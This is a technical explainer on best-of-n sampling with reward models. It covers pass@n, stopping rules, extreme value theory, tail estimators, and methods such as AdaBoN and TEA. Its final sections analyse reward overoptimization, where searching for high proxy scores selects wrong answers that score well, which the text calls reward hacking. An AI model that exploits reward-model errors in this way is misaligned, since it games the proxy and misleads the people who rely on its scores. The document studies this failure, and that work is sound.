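# Heavy-tailed rewards and the point at which best-of-n sampling stops improving answers

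## Best-of-n sampling and what it means to stop improving

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The user draws n answers to the same prompt, scores each with a second model, and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) lists two other names for the method, rejection sampling and reranking. Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that machine translation researchers have long reranked candidate outputs this way, typically where training a complex model would have cost too much.

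The second model is a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. For any one prompt, a higher number is supposed to mean a better answer. Developers train some reward models to predict which answers people prefer and others to predict whether a solution is correct.

In an invented example, a user asks a language model what an £80 coat costs after a 25% cut, followed by a 10% cut to the reduced price. The model writes four answers. The reward model gives −0.4 to £72 (which leaves out the first cut), 0.3 to £60 (which leaves out the second), 1.4 to £54, and 1.9 to £52. Best-of-4 returns the highest-scoring answer, £52, which comes from adding the two percentages and taking 35% off the original price. The right price is £54. If the user had drawn only the £60 and £54 answers, best-of-2 would have returned the right price, so the extra samples made the result worse.

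The proxy score is the number the reward model gives an answer. It stands in for true quality, which is defined differently for different tasks. On a verifiable task, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests, true quality is correctness, which a program can check. On a preference benchmark, the answers have no checkable solution, so people or a judge model compare them, and their verdict serves as true quality. That verdict is noisy, which makes these curves harder to measure.

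### The curve of true quality against n

One way to see how n affects answers is to run best-of-n on many prompts and plot the average true quality of the returned answers against n. The curve can rise, reach a plateau, or turn down. A plateau is a range of n in which more samples change true quality too little to measure. If the curve turns down, true quality falls as n grows past some value. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) attributes such falls to reward hacking, in which a search for high scores finds bad answers that score well.

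Accuracy can change direction as n grows. In a preprint on verifiable tasks, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) classify curves by whether the second sample helps and whether accuracy approaches 100% or zero as n goes to infinity. The four resulting patterns are steady improvement, a dip followed by recovery, a rise followed by a fall, and steady decline. They leave out plateaus because, at least for bell-shaped score distributions, they expect curves that settle strictly between zero and 100% to be very rare. A measured plateau doesn't show that a curve has settled, since a curve that is still rising slowly also looks flat if the test set is small.

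### Highest score, pass@n and the quality of the returned answer

Much confusion about when best-of-n "saturates" comes from mixing up quantities that level off at different n.

The highest proxy score among n answers can't fall as n grows, because a new answer replaces the current best only if it scores higher. Pass@n, the chance that at least one of the n answers is correct, can't fall either. But the true quality of the selected answer can fall, because a wrong answer with a higher proxy score can replace a correct one.

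If a model answers a given prompt correctly 10% of the time, n independent answers are all wrong with probability 0.9ⁿ. So pass@n for that prompt is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 34% at n = 4, 81% at n = 16 and 99.9% at n = 64. For a small success rate p, pass@n is close to 1 − e^(−np), the form Yano and colleagues use, and most of the gain comes by the time n is a few times 1/p.

A test set's average success rate is not enough to predict its pass@n, because the set mixes easy and hard prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 20% and the other half can never be solved. The average is 10%, but pass@16 is only about 49%, compared with about 81% if every prompt had a 10% success rate. Success rates on real problems vary at least as widely. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, shows three programming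 problems that one model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. Two samples give a 99% chance of solving the easiest problem, while a hundred give only about a 39% chance on the hardest.

All of this assumes fixed sampling settings. Xiao and Zhu warn that a language model's candidates often differ only in wording, in which case extra draws add little. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature (the setting for how random the model's choices are) depended on n. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred.

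Pass@n is what a perfect selector would achieve, and actual selectors can fall far short of it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the strongest Codex model solved 37.7% with one sample. With a hundred samples per problem, at least one passed the unit tests on 77.5% of problems. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model itself, they got 44.5%. Log-probability served the purpose of a reward model here, and it captured only about 7 of the 40 percentage points that perfect selection would have added.

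A reward model that only accepts or rejects answers shows how best-of-n accuracy can plateau while pass@n is still climbing. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for this case. Let p be the chance that an answer is correct, α the chance that the model accepts a wrong answer, and β the chance that it rejects a correct one. The model accepts a random answer with probability q = (1 − p)α + p(1 − β). Best-of-n returns an accepted answer whenever there is one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, and that answer is correct with probability p(1 − β)/q, the model's precision. If the model rejects every answer, best-of-n returns one of them at random.

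If p = 10%, α = 5% and β = 20%, then q is 12.5% and precision is 64%. When an accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0, the three quantities are as follows.

| n | Average highest score | pass@n | Returned answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 19% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 34% | 28% |
| 8 | 0.66 | 57% | 43% |
| 16 | 0.88 | 81% | 57% |
| 32 | 0.99 | 97% | 63% |
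| 64 | 1.00 | 99.9% | 64% |

Accuracy can never pass 64% here, however many samples are drawn, because more than a third of accepted answers are wrong and the score does not distinguish them from the correct ones. Accuracy does not fall either, since with a yes/no score no later sample can score higher than an accepted answer. Most reward models give graded scores, so the highest score can keep rising long after accuracy has flattened or begun to fall, at a rate that depends on the tail of the score distribution.

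### Where to stop

A usable stopping point is the smallest n after which every further doubling adds less true quality than the margin of error. We use doublings because the gain from a single extra sample soon becomes too small to measure. In the table's example, the 33rd sample adds about a tenth of a percentage point. The condition must hold for every further doubling, not just the next one, as the test set of 164 problems shows.

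For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error on m prompts is roughly 98/√m percentage points, or 7.7 points on 164 problems. In the table's example, doubling from 16 to 32 samples adds 6.4 points and later doublings add less, so the stopping point is 16. A rule that stopped at the first gain below the margin would stop at one sample, because doubling from one to two adds only 6.8 points. With the same language model and reward model, the stopping point rises when more prompts are used. On 1,319 questions, the size of the GSM8K test set of school mathematics, the margin is 2.7 points and the stopping point is 32. On 15,000 prompts, the margin is 0.8 points, just under the gain from doubling 32 samples to 64, and the stopping point is 64.

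Any reported stopping point therefore depends partly on the test set and partly on how much compute a sample takes. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the choice of n as a trade-off between reward and compute, with diminishing returns to each further answer. Doubling n requires n more answers, so each doubling takes twice as much compute as the one before. In the table's example, the step from 8 to 16 adds about 1.7 points per extra sample, the step from 16 to 32 about 0.4, and the step from 32 to 64 less than 0.03. Someone who wants at least one point per extra sample stops at 16, even with a test set of a million prompts. If each sample takes a tenth of the compute and the same person settles for a tenth of a point, they stop at 32.

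Similarly, a fall in accuracy counts as a downturn only if it is larger than the margin of error. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, a preprint, drew 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with several reward models. With Tulu-3 8B as the reward model, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and was half a point lower at 256. The 95% interval for that drop, from −1.2 to 2.2 points, included zero, so they did not count it as a downturn. When they showed the same reward model the answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 points, which is a downturn because the interval, from 3.2 to 8.8, excluded zero. Their intervals also allow for picking the peak after seeing the curve, which otherwise makes chance dips look real. They are still much narrower than the rough formula gives for 500 prompts (4.4 points either way), because comparing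 two values of n on the same prompts and answers cancels much of the noise.

### Measuring the curve from a fixed pool

The usual way to measure the curve is to draw a pool of K answers per prompt once, score them all, and compute the average score of the answer best-of-n would pick across every subset of size n. The more direct method is to run best-of-n many times at each n, which *WebGPT* (2021), the report on an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, calls very wasteful. Each estimate uses n answers, and those answers aren't reused for other values of n.

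Sort the pool by proxy score, so that rank 1 is the lowest and rank K the highest. There are C(K, n) ways to choose n answers out of K, all equally likely. The answer at rank j wins when it is in the subset and the other n − 1 members all come from the j − 1 answers below it, which can happen in C(j − 1, n − 1) ways. Its chance of winning is therefore

C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n).

Multiply each answer's true quality by its chance of winning, add up, and average over prompts. With the four coat answers as the pool and n = 2, the chances from lowest to highest score are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The correct answer sits at rank 3, so best-of-2 is right a third of the time. Putting the scores in place of true quality gives the average highest score. The whole pool gives:

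| n | Average highest score | pass@n | Returned answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 1.47 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 1.78 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.90 | 100% | 0% |

The pass@n column uses a related formula from Chen and colleagues. If c of the K answers are correct, pass@n is 1 − C(K − c, n)/C(K, n). Chen and colleagues used pools of 200 answers to estimate pass@n for n up to 100. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula holds only for independent answers to the same prompt, and criticises work that replaces the number of answers with the number of test cases for a single program.

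Gui and colleagues state that the subset average is unbiased for every n up to K. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares drawing the subsets with and without replacement to estimate the average highest score. It reports that drawing with replacement gives estimates that are too low, because repeated draws of the same answer take places that other answers could have filled. For the coat pool at n = 4, drawing with replacement would give 1.67 instead of 1.90.

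The estimate is unbiased but can still be imprecise. The top-scoring answer in a pool of K is selected with probability n/K, so at n = K each prompt contributes the quality of only one answer, which makes the right-hand end of the curve the least reliable. Large pools help, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses 8,192 answers per prompt.

When a model's score also stands in for true quality, using the same noisy scores to pick the winner and grade it makes the winner look better than it is, because errors in its favor helped it win. WebGPT's developers picked answers with one reward model and graded them with another, trained on separate data. Their estimates matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but they expected the estimates to be too high at sufficiently large n, once the search began to exploit the second model's errors as well. *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026)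 covers the case where a noisy judge gives each answer several independent scores. It proves that, without further assumptions about the noise, an exactly unbiased estimate exists only if the selector uses fewer scores per answer than were collected, leaving at least one for grading.

For n larger than K, the method has no subsets to average over, and extending the curve by eye is unsafe. Gui and colleagues prove that for any pool size there is a second curve that matches the first arbitrarily closely up to n = K and later falls back to the average quality of a random answer. A very rare fault can cause this. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is wrong but outscores everything else. A set of 256 answers contains such an answer about 2.5% of the time, so the fault lowers accuracy by at most 2.5 points at n = 256, a drop that a test on a few hundred prompts could miss. At n = 10,000 a faulty answer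 is selected 63% of the time, and at n = 50,000 almost always.

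## Reward tails and the growth of the highest score

Extrapolating an accuracy curve beyond the pool is unreliable, but the highest proxy score is easier to predict. Its growth with n depends only on the distribution of scores for the prompt. At large n, it depends almost entirely on the upper tail, which is the chance that an answer scores above some high level t. The highest score soon grows very slowly if this chance shrinks quickly as t rises, but much higher scores keep appearing if the chance shrinks slowly.

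### Light, exponential, heavy and bounded tails

A light tail falls faster than any exponential function, as the tail of the normal distribution (the bell curve) does. An exponential tail falls like e^(−λt) for some rate λ, and some textbooks count it as light. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential. The standard examples are power laws, which fall like t^(−ν), where ν is the tail index and a smaller ν means a heavier tail. A bounded distribution has an upper limit on its scores.

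A standard normal variable exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000 draws and 8 less than once in a thousand trillion. An exponential variable with mean 1 exceeds 4 in 1.8% of draws and 8 in 0.03%. A Pareto variable, the simplest power law, with index 2 and a minimum of 1, exceeds 4 in 6.3% of draws and 8 in 1.6%. Doubling the threshold divides the Pareto probability by four, however high the threshold is.

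### The three limits

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the central result of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima. It concerns the highest of n independent draws from one distribution, shifted and rescaled by amounts that depend on n. If this rescaled maximum settles into a stable spread of values as n grows, that spread must have one of three shapes, apart from shifts and changes of scale.

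- The Gumbel distribution, with cumulative probability exp(−e^(−x)), is the limit for normal and exponential draws.
- The Fréchet distribution, exp(−x^(−ν)) for positive x, is the limit for power laws with tail index ν.
- The Weibull distribution, exp(−(−x)^a) for negative x, is the limit for bounded distributions whose chance of landing within a small distance u of the ceiling shrinks like u^a.

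These classes don't correspond exactly to light and heavy tails. The lognormal distribution, for example, has a heavy tail but a Gumbel limit. The theorem also applies only if the rescaled highest score converges to a non-degenerate limit, which doesn't always happen. If a reward model gives only scores of 0 or 1, the highest score is soon almost always 1 as n grows, and no rescaling produces any of the three limits.

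### What a fourfold increase in n buys

The highest of n draws usually lies near the level that one draw in n exceeds. That level is ln n for the exponential distribution with mean 1, √n for the Pareto distribution with index 2, 1 − 1/n for the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and somewhat below √(2 ln n) for the standard normal distribution. The table gives the exact expected highest value, with the gain over the row above, calculated before rounding, in brackets.

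| n | Normal (mean 0, s.d. 1) | Exponential (mean 1) | Pareto (index 2) | Uniform (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 1.03 (+1.03) | 2.08 (+1.08) | 3.66 (+1.66) | 0.800 (+0.300) |
| 16 | 1.77 (+0.74) | 3.38 (+1.30) | 7.15 (+3.49) | 0.941 (+0.141) |
| 64 | 2.34 (+0.58) | 4.74 (+1.36) | 14.21 (+7.06) | 0.985 (+0.043) |
| 256 | 2.83 (+0.48) | 6.12 (+1.38) | 28.37 (+14.17) | 0.996 (+0.012) |

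With normally distributed rewards, each fourfold increase in n raises the expected highest score by less than the one before. With exponential rewards, it adds a nearly constant amount, which approaches ln 4, or 1.39. With Pareto rewards of tail index 2, the expected highest score is about 1.77√n for large n, so each fourfold increase doubles it. For a general tail index ν above 1, it grows like n^(1/ν), so a fourfold increase multiplies it by 1.41 when ν = 4. With uniform rewards, each fourfold increase removes about three quarters of the remaining gap to the maximum possible score.

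After 256 samples, raising the expected highest value by one more unit requires increasing the total to about 9,000 samples under the normal distribution, 700 under the exponential and 275 under the Pareto. No number of samples is enough under the uniform.

Even when rewards follow a power law, returns per sample diminish. Raman, Asi and Kale (2026) prove in *AdaBoN* that for any distribution with a finite mean, each further draw adds no more to the expected highest value than the draw before it. A new draw raises the highest value only by the amount it exceeds the current best, which gets harder to beat. In the Pareto column, the step from 1 to 4 draws adds about 0.55 per extra draw, and the step from 64 to 256 adds about 0.07. The total gain per step still doubles because each step contains four times as many draws as the one before.

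### Two meanings of "heavy tail"

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, a preprint, use "heavy tail" in a sense that is close to the opposite of the usual one. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and model the gap to the ceiling, U = 1 − score, by

Pr(U ≤ u) = u^(1/κ),

where κ differs from prompt to prompt. They call the tail heavy when κ is large. At κ = 2, about 32% of answers score above 0.9, while at κ = 0.5 only 1% do. A "heavy" tail in this sense means that many answers score near the ceiling. In extreme value theory all these distributions are bounded and have a Weibull limit, and none of them is heavy.

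For large n the expected gap after n draws shrinks like n^(−κ), so a fourfold increase in n divides it by about 16 when κ = 2 and by about 2 when κ = 0.5. The expected highest scores are:

| n | κ = 0.5 ("light") | κ = 2 ("heavy") |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.594 | 0.933 |
| 16 | 0.783 | 0.993 |
| 64 | 0.890 | 0.9995 |
| 256 | 0.945 | 0.99997 |

At n = 16 the gap is about 0.007 for κ = 2 and 0.22 for κ = 0.5. So a "heavy" tail in the Best-of-Tails sense makes the highest score level off early, whereas a power-law tail keeps it rising. In their introduction, Hsu and colleagues link heavy tails with substantial headroom for exploration, but this fits a power law better than their own formula, under which a prompt with κ = 2 has almost no headroom left after 16 samples.

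Changing the scale partly reconciles the two usages. If U follows this model, then −ln U has an exponential distribution with mean κ, so a larger κ does mean a longer tail on the logarithmic scale. Since −ln U rises whenever the score rises, best-of-n returns the same answer on both scales. The highest score among the same answers can therefore level off just below 1 on the original scale while rising by about 1.39κ on the logarithmic scale each time n quadruples.

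Best-of-n can keep changing its answer even after the highest score has almost stopped rising. If no two answers tie, the nth draw has the highest score so far with probability 1/n, whatever the shape of the reward's tail. Going from 16 samples to 64 therefore replaces the selected answer three times out of four, even when the score improves by less than 0.01, and the new answer may be no better.

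### The Hill estimator

Hsu and colleagues estimate κ separately for each prompt, because they use it to decide how strongly to favor high scores. Their tool is the Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill introduced in 1975. In its usual form it takes the k highest values, divides each by the (k + 1)th highest, and averages the natural logarithms of the ratios. For a power law, this average estimates 1/ν. Hsu and colleagues apply the same idea to gaps below the ceiling. If r₁ is the highest score, r₂ the next, and so on, the estimate is

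κ̂ = (1/k) × the sum over i = 1 to k of ln[(1 − r_(k+1)) / (1 − r_i)].

Suppose the four highest scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and k = 3. Their gaps from 1 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. Dividing the largest gap by each of the others gives 8, 4 and 2, and the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios is the estimate, 1.39. If the top score were 0.99 instead, the estimate would be 1.92. If it were exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero.

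This sensitivity matters most in small samples. When the model holds exactly, the standard error of κ̂ is κ/√k. Hsu and colleagues set k to about √n, so the standard error is 50% of κ with 16 answers (k = 4), 38% with 49 and 18% with 1,024. They warn that the estimate can have high variance below 50 samples, and that a score distribution with several peaks can distort it. Many practical uses of best-of-n draw fewer than 50 answers, where the estimate is least reliable.

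The estimate also depends on the choice of ceiling. Many reward models have no natural maximum, so someone has to pick one to divide by. If the ceiling in the example were 1.2 rather than 1, the same four scores would give κ̂ = 0.66, less than half the original estimate. Changing the ceiling can therefore move a prompt from "heavy" toward "light" even though its answers and their ranking stay the same.

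### Forecasting the highest score from a small sample

The growth table suggests a way to forecast the highest score at large n: identify the tail from a small sample, then read off how the maximum grows. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, a preprint, do this with a normal tail. In their experiments they take the top fifth of a score distribution to coincide with the top fifth of some normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The other four fifths can have almost any shape. The expected highest score at large n is then very close to

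μ + σE(n),

where E(n) is the expected highest of n standard normal draws, as in the normal column of the growth table. Given m scores, with m much smaller than n, the procedure is as follows.

1. Keep the top tenth of the scores and compute their mean and standard deviation. Using a tenth rather than the full fifth leaves a margin in case the normal shape breaks down near the cut-off.
2. Divide that standard deviation by 0.411 to estimate σ, because the top tenth of a normal distribution has 41.1% of the spread of the whole.
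3. Subtract 1.755σ from the mean of the top tenth to estimate μ, because that mean lies 1.755 standard deviations above the center of a normal distribution.
4. Compute μ + σE(n) for the n of interest.

If the top tenth of a sample has mean 8.5 and standard deviation 0.82, then σ is about 2.0 and μ about 5.0. The forecast for the highest score is 9.7 at n = 64 and 11.5 at n = 1,000.

Li and colleagues prove that, if the tail assumption holds, the error is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than a constant times

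√(ln n · ln(1/δ) / m) + 0.9ⁿ.

The first term comes from estimating the tail with only m scores. It grows so slowly with n that the bound for a forecast at n = 10,000 is only about 15% larger than the bound at n = 1,000. The second term covers the case in which none of the n answers lands in the top tenth, and it falls to about 0.001 by n = 64. The constant in the theorem is unspecified, so the bound shows how the error scales but not how large it is for any particular model.

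The evidence for the normal tail comes from a narrow set of cases. Li and colleagues took two partial solutions that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, had written for a competition mathematics problem. They drew 5,000 completions of each and scored them with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. A normal distribution fitted to all the scores gave R² values of 0.985 and 0.971 (1 is a perfect fit). When they fitted only the top fifth, the values rose to 0.996 and 0.999. Plots for nine more partial solutions, with the same two models, looked similar. But a high R² is easy to get here, because R² compares two sorted lists and most of the thousand points in the top fifth lie well below the maximum.

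Fitting the wrong tail causes little error at moderate n but more as n grows. Suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the sample is large enough to measure the top tenth perfectly. At n = 64, the normal-tail formula gives an expected highest score of 4.73, and the true value is 4.74. It gives 5.91 against 6.12 at n = 256, and 8.40 against 9.79 at n = 10,000. The one-in-10,000 fault that makes extrapolating accuracy fail is a worse problem, because even a sample of 5,000 answers contains no example of it about 60% of the time.

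### Using the forecast to guide a search

Li and colleagues use the forecast in a method called Scaling-Law Guided Search. It generates several openings of an answer, each 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and completes each opening m times. It then forecasts the highest score each opening would reach at large n, and uses the rest of the budget to generate more completions of the most promising one.

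Their main theorem bounds regret, the shortfall against an ideal searcher. With a budget of b, the ideal searcher sees b openings, knows the exact score distribution of each without sampling, and completes the best one b times. With n samples, guided search has an expected highest score at least equal to that of the ideal searcher with a budget of n/(2m), minus a constant times ln n/√m. If m grows like (ln n)³, the shortfall tends to zero under some further conditions, but slowly. The term ln n/√m is then proportional to 1/√(ln n), which falls only from 0.38 at n = 1,000 to 0.27 at n = 1,000,000. The experiments with n = 1,000 used m = 65, so the theorem compares guided search with an ideal searcher that has a budget of only seven.

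In a simplified case where all the distributions are normal, the search with n samples matches best-of-n with n^(1+γ) samples once n is large enough. The value of γ is at most 1/8, reached when the choice of opening and the choice of completion contribute equal spread. At that maximum, a search with 1,000 samples would match about 2,370 ordinary samples.

Li and colleagues test the search on competition mathematics but do not measure the forecast's error. They report higher total scores than best-of-n at every budget they tried, with both methods given the same budget. The size of the gain is unclear because they give two different best-of-1,000 totals for a 7-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students. The total is 247.1 in one paragraph and 337.9 in the next. The clearest sign that the forecast helps comes from the smaller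 model at n = 500, where choosing the opening by its forecast gave a total of 91.2, compared with 61.5 when choosing it by its average score.

Their samples were small for estimating a tail. At n = 100, each opening had 20 completions, so the top tenth was two scores. At n = 1,000, the top tenth was about seven scores. At all these budgets, they also screened the openings first, keeping those whose first completion scored well, which may account for part of the gain over best-of-n.

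### Dividing a budget between prompts

Forecasts can also help when several prompts share one budget. Raman and colleagues give an example with two prompts whose answers score 1 or 0. Each answer has a 0.95 probability of scoring 1 for the first prompt and 0.05 for the second. Drawing 25 answers for each prompt gives an expected total of 1.72 for the two prompts' highest scores. Drawing ten for each and then giving the remaining 30 to whichever prompt still has no 1 raises that total to 1.87.

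AdaBoN extends this idea to graded scores. In the main experiments, Raman and colleagues used batches of five prompts with an average budget of 120 answers per prompt. They generated 90 answers for each prompt, estimated the score distributions, and allocated the remaining 150 answers one at a time to the prompt with the largest expected gain.

They estimated each score distribution by Gaussian kernel density estimation, which replaces every observed score with a small bell curve and adds the curves together. Across 12 pairs of language model and reward model, the distributions were mostly smooth, with a few peaks and sometimes a skew. A single normal or skew-normal distribution fitted to all the scores worked less well for most pairs. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the main body of the distribution is often far from normal even where the upper tail looks normal.

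Li and colleagues object that kernel estimates extrapolate poorly beyond the observed scores. Above the highest observed score, the estimate contains only the edges of the bell curves, which are about 0.4 standard deviations wide with 90 samples. This matters less for AdaBoN than for a forecast from 65 samples to 1,000, because AdaBoN has already drawn three quarters of its budget, and even a prompt that received all the remaining answers would have only 240 in total.

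On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, AdaBoN beat an equal split of the budget in a median of 54% to 62% of runs, depending on the pair of models. It performed about as well as equal splits with 20% more answers. Its win rate was lowest with the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the reward model ArmoRM. For most prompts, this pair's scores were left-skewed, with a long tail of poor answers and a cluster near the top. An equal split is then close to the best possible, because a few draws reach the cluster and further draws add little for any prompt. On a set of safety prompts, AdaBoN won a median of only 49% of runs with this pair.

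Raman and colleagues also tried dividing the remaining answers in proportion to each prompt's standard deviation, but this did no better than an equal split. This may be because the spread of all the scores is a poor guide to the upper tail, or because the rule, unlike AdaBoN, ignores the best score each prompt already has. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Training a model for a higher maximum

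Training usually raises the average score of a single answer, but if users will run best-of-n, the highest score among the n answers is what matters. In a second preprint, *What should post-training optimize?*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) turn their forecast of the highest score into a training target called Tail-Extrapolated Advantage (TEA). For each training prompt, the model writes 64 answers. The target is the mean score of the top quarter plus about 2.7 times its standard deviation, which approximates the expected highest of 128 scores under the normal-tail assumption. Training then favors answers that raise this forecast, without drawing 128 answers per prompt.

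They compared TEA with GRPO, a common training method that judges each answer against the average for its prompt. After training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with each method, they drew 256 answers to each of 250 new prompts. The average highest proxy scores, with the gain from each fourfold increase in brackets, were:

| n | GRPO | TEA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.13 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 4.72 (+5.8) | 6.28 (+5.7) |
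| 16 | 8.40 (+3.7) | 9.88 (+3.6) |
| 64 | 11.03 (+2.6) | 12.57 (+2.7) |
| 256 | 13.27 (+2.2) | 14.75 (+2.2) |

These figures allow a rough test of the normal-tail formula. If every prompt has a normal tail, the gain from n = 64 to 256 should be about 0.84 times the gain from 16 to 64. That predicts gains of 2.20 for the GRPO model and 2.25 for the TEA model, and the measured gains were 2.24 and 2.18. An exponential tail would have predicted about 2.7 for each, and a Pareto tail with index 2 would have predicted more than 5. For this language model and reward model, the average highest score therefore grows roughly as a normal tail predicts, at least up to n = 256, where it is still rising by more than two points per fourfold increase in n.

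The evidence for the training method is more mixed. TEA's model scores higher at n = 128 than GRPO's does at n = 256, so switching from GRPO to TEA at n = 128 helps more than doubling n. But TEA's lead is larger at n = 1 (1.7 points) than at n = 256 (1.5 points), so in this test it mainly shifted the whole distribution upward rather than lengthening the upper tail. With a different language model, Qwen3-4B, the lead grew from 0.8 points to 3.5, which is closer to the method's intended effect.

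TEA's lead at n = 512 fell from 1.5 points to 0.5 when its target was the highest of 512 answers instead of the highest of 128. With perfectly accurate forecasts, the 512-answer target should have done better, because it matched the test. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the noise and bias of estimating a tail from few samples.

### What the forecasts predict

Scaling-Law Guided Search, AdaBoN and TEA all predict the proxy score, not true quality. The guided-search experiments used mathematics problems with known answers, but their main measure was the reward model's total score rather than the number of problems solved. Li and colleagues leave the errors of imperfect reward models to future work. Raman and colleagues report win rates because a reward model's scores are often meaningful only relative to one another, but those win rates are based on the same reward model that is used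 to pick the answers.

Li and colleagues used a separate language model, DeepSeek-v4 Pro, to compare the answers that best-of-128 had picked from the TEA and GRPO models. It chose TEA's answer on 60.8% of the 250 prompts, whereas the reward model had scored TEA's answer higher on 78.4%. Some of the gain in score therefore reflects answers that a separate judge also rates as better. However, the comparison was between two trained models at the same n, so we can't tell from it whether the answers picked from 256 samples were better than those picked from 16.

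## When a higher score no longer means a better answer

To predict true quality rather than the proxy score, we need to know how good answers are at each score level. The calibration curve Q(u) gives the average true quality of answers at quantile u of the scores for their prompt, so Q(0.99) is the average quality of answers that outscore exactly 99% of the others.

### From score ranks to quality

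Suppose no two answers tie. The quantiles of n independent answers are then n independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An answer at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 answers all lie below it, which happens with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n answers could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density nu^(n−1). Averaging Q over that density gives the expected true quality of the returned answer:

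V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du.

Gui and colleagues base their whole analysis on this identity, which they credit to earlier work. As n grows, the weight nu^(n−1) quickly shifts toward the highest scores. The winner comes from the top 1% of scores with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% at n = 16, 47% at n = 64 and 92% at n = 256.

A second formula gives the value of one more sample:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

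A new answer changes the result only if it beats the current best. It moves the selected score from below quantile u to above it when all n earlier answers fall below that quantile and the new one falls above, which has probability uⁿ(1 − u). Since this probability is never negative, V can fall only if Q falls over some range of scores.

The converse doesn't hold, because V can keep rising if Q dips and recovers. But Gui and colleagues prove that V can't change direction more often than Q does. If Q has a single peak, then once an extra sample fails to help, no later sample will help. This guarantee applies to the curve averaged over prompts only if the averaged Q also has a single peak. A mixture of easy and hard prompts can give the averaged Q several peaks.

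If even a small share of answers are wrong but score highest, accuracy can fall sharply as n grows. Suppose an answer at score quantile u is correct with probability Q(u) = u up to quantile 0.99, and every answer above that is wrong. A random answer is correct 49% of the time. Best-of-n accuracy peaks at 81% for n = 9 and 10, then falls to 51% at n = 64 and 8% at n = 256. The fault would barely affect a test of how well the scores rank random pairs of answers, because it involves only 1% of answers.

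In general, if quality runs from 0 to 1, changing Q only in the top fraction δ of scores can change V(n) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is no more than nδ. The top 1% of scores can shift accuracy by at most 3 points at n = 3, but they determine almost all of it at n = 500. Their influence becomes large around n = 1/δ. The same bound applies to the one-in-10,000 fault described earlier, with δ = 0.0001. V(n) can peak well before n = 1/δ, as in the 1% example, because the gains from the sound part of the curve shrink while the risk of selecting a faulty answer grows.

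### The heavy-tail argument

One way to make Q fall at the top is a heavy-tailed scoring error. The argument has four premises.

1. The proxy score equals true quality plus an error.
2. True quality is bounded.
3. The error is independent of quality, so good and bad answers draw their errors from the same distribution.
4. The upper tail of the error is heavy.

If all four hold, a sufficiently extreme score reveals nothing about quality. As n grows, the returned answer becomes no better on average than a random one. So if any value of n beats random choice, some finite n is the best. (Gui and colleagues' proof also needs the slope of the error's log-density to settle down far out in the tail, as it does for the standard heavy-tailed distributions.)

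A binary case shows the mechanism. Suppose 30% of the answers to a prompt are correct, and correct answers have quality 1 and wrong ones 0. A correct answer with score s must have an error of s − 1, and a wrong answer with the same score must have an error of s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are

(0.3 / 0.7) × f(s − 1) / f(s),

where f is the density of the error. What matters is how much likelier the smaller error is.

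- For a normal error with standard deviation 1, the ratio is e^(s − 1/2). It grows without limit, so very high scores almost guarantee a correct answer.
- A Laplace error has an exponential tail on each side. With scale 1, the ratio is e, or about 2.72, for every score above 1. The odds are then 1.16, so 54% of these answers are correct however high they score.
- A Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom has a power-law tail with index 3. The ratio rises to 3.1 near s = 2.3 and then falls back toward 1. At s = 100, an error of 99 is only 4% likelier than an error of 100.

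Putting these odds into the identity gives the accuracy of best-of-n.

| n | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| 16 | 70% | 54% | 53% |
| 64 | 82% | 54% | 48% |
| 256 | 88% | 54% | 42% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 54% | 31% |

At n = 16, the Laplace and Student-t curves differ by about a point, so a test that stopped there could hardly distinguish a permanent plateau from the start of a long decline. The normal curve keeps rising, but slowly, with the share of wrong answers shrinking more slowly than any power of n.

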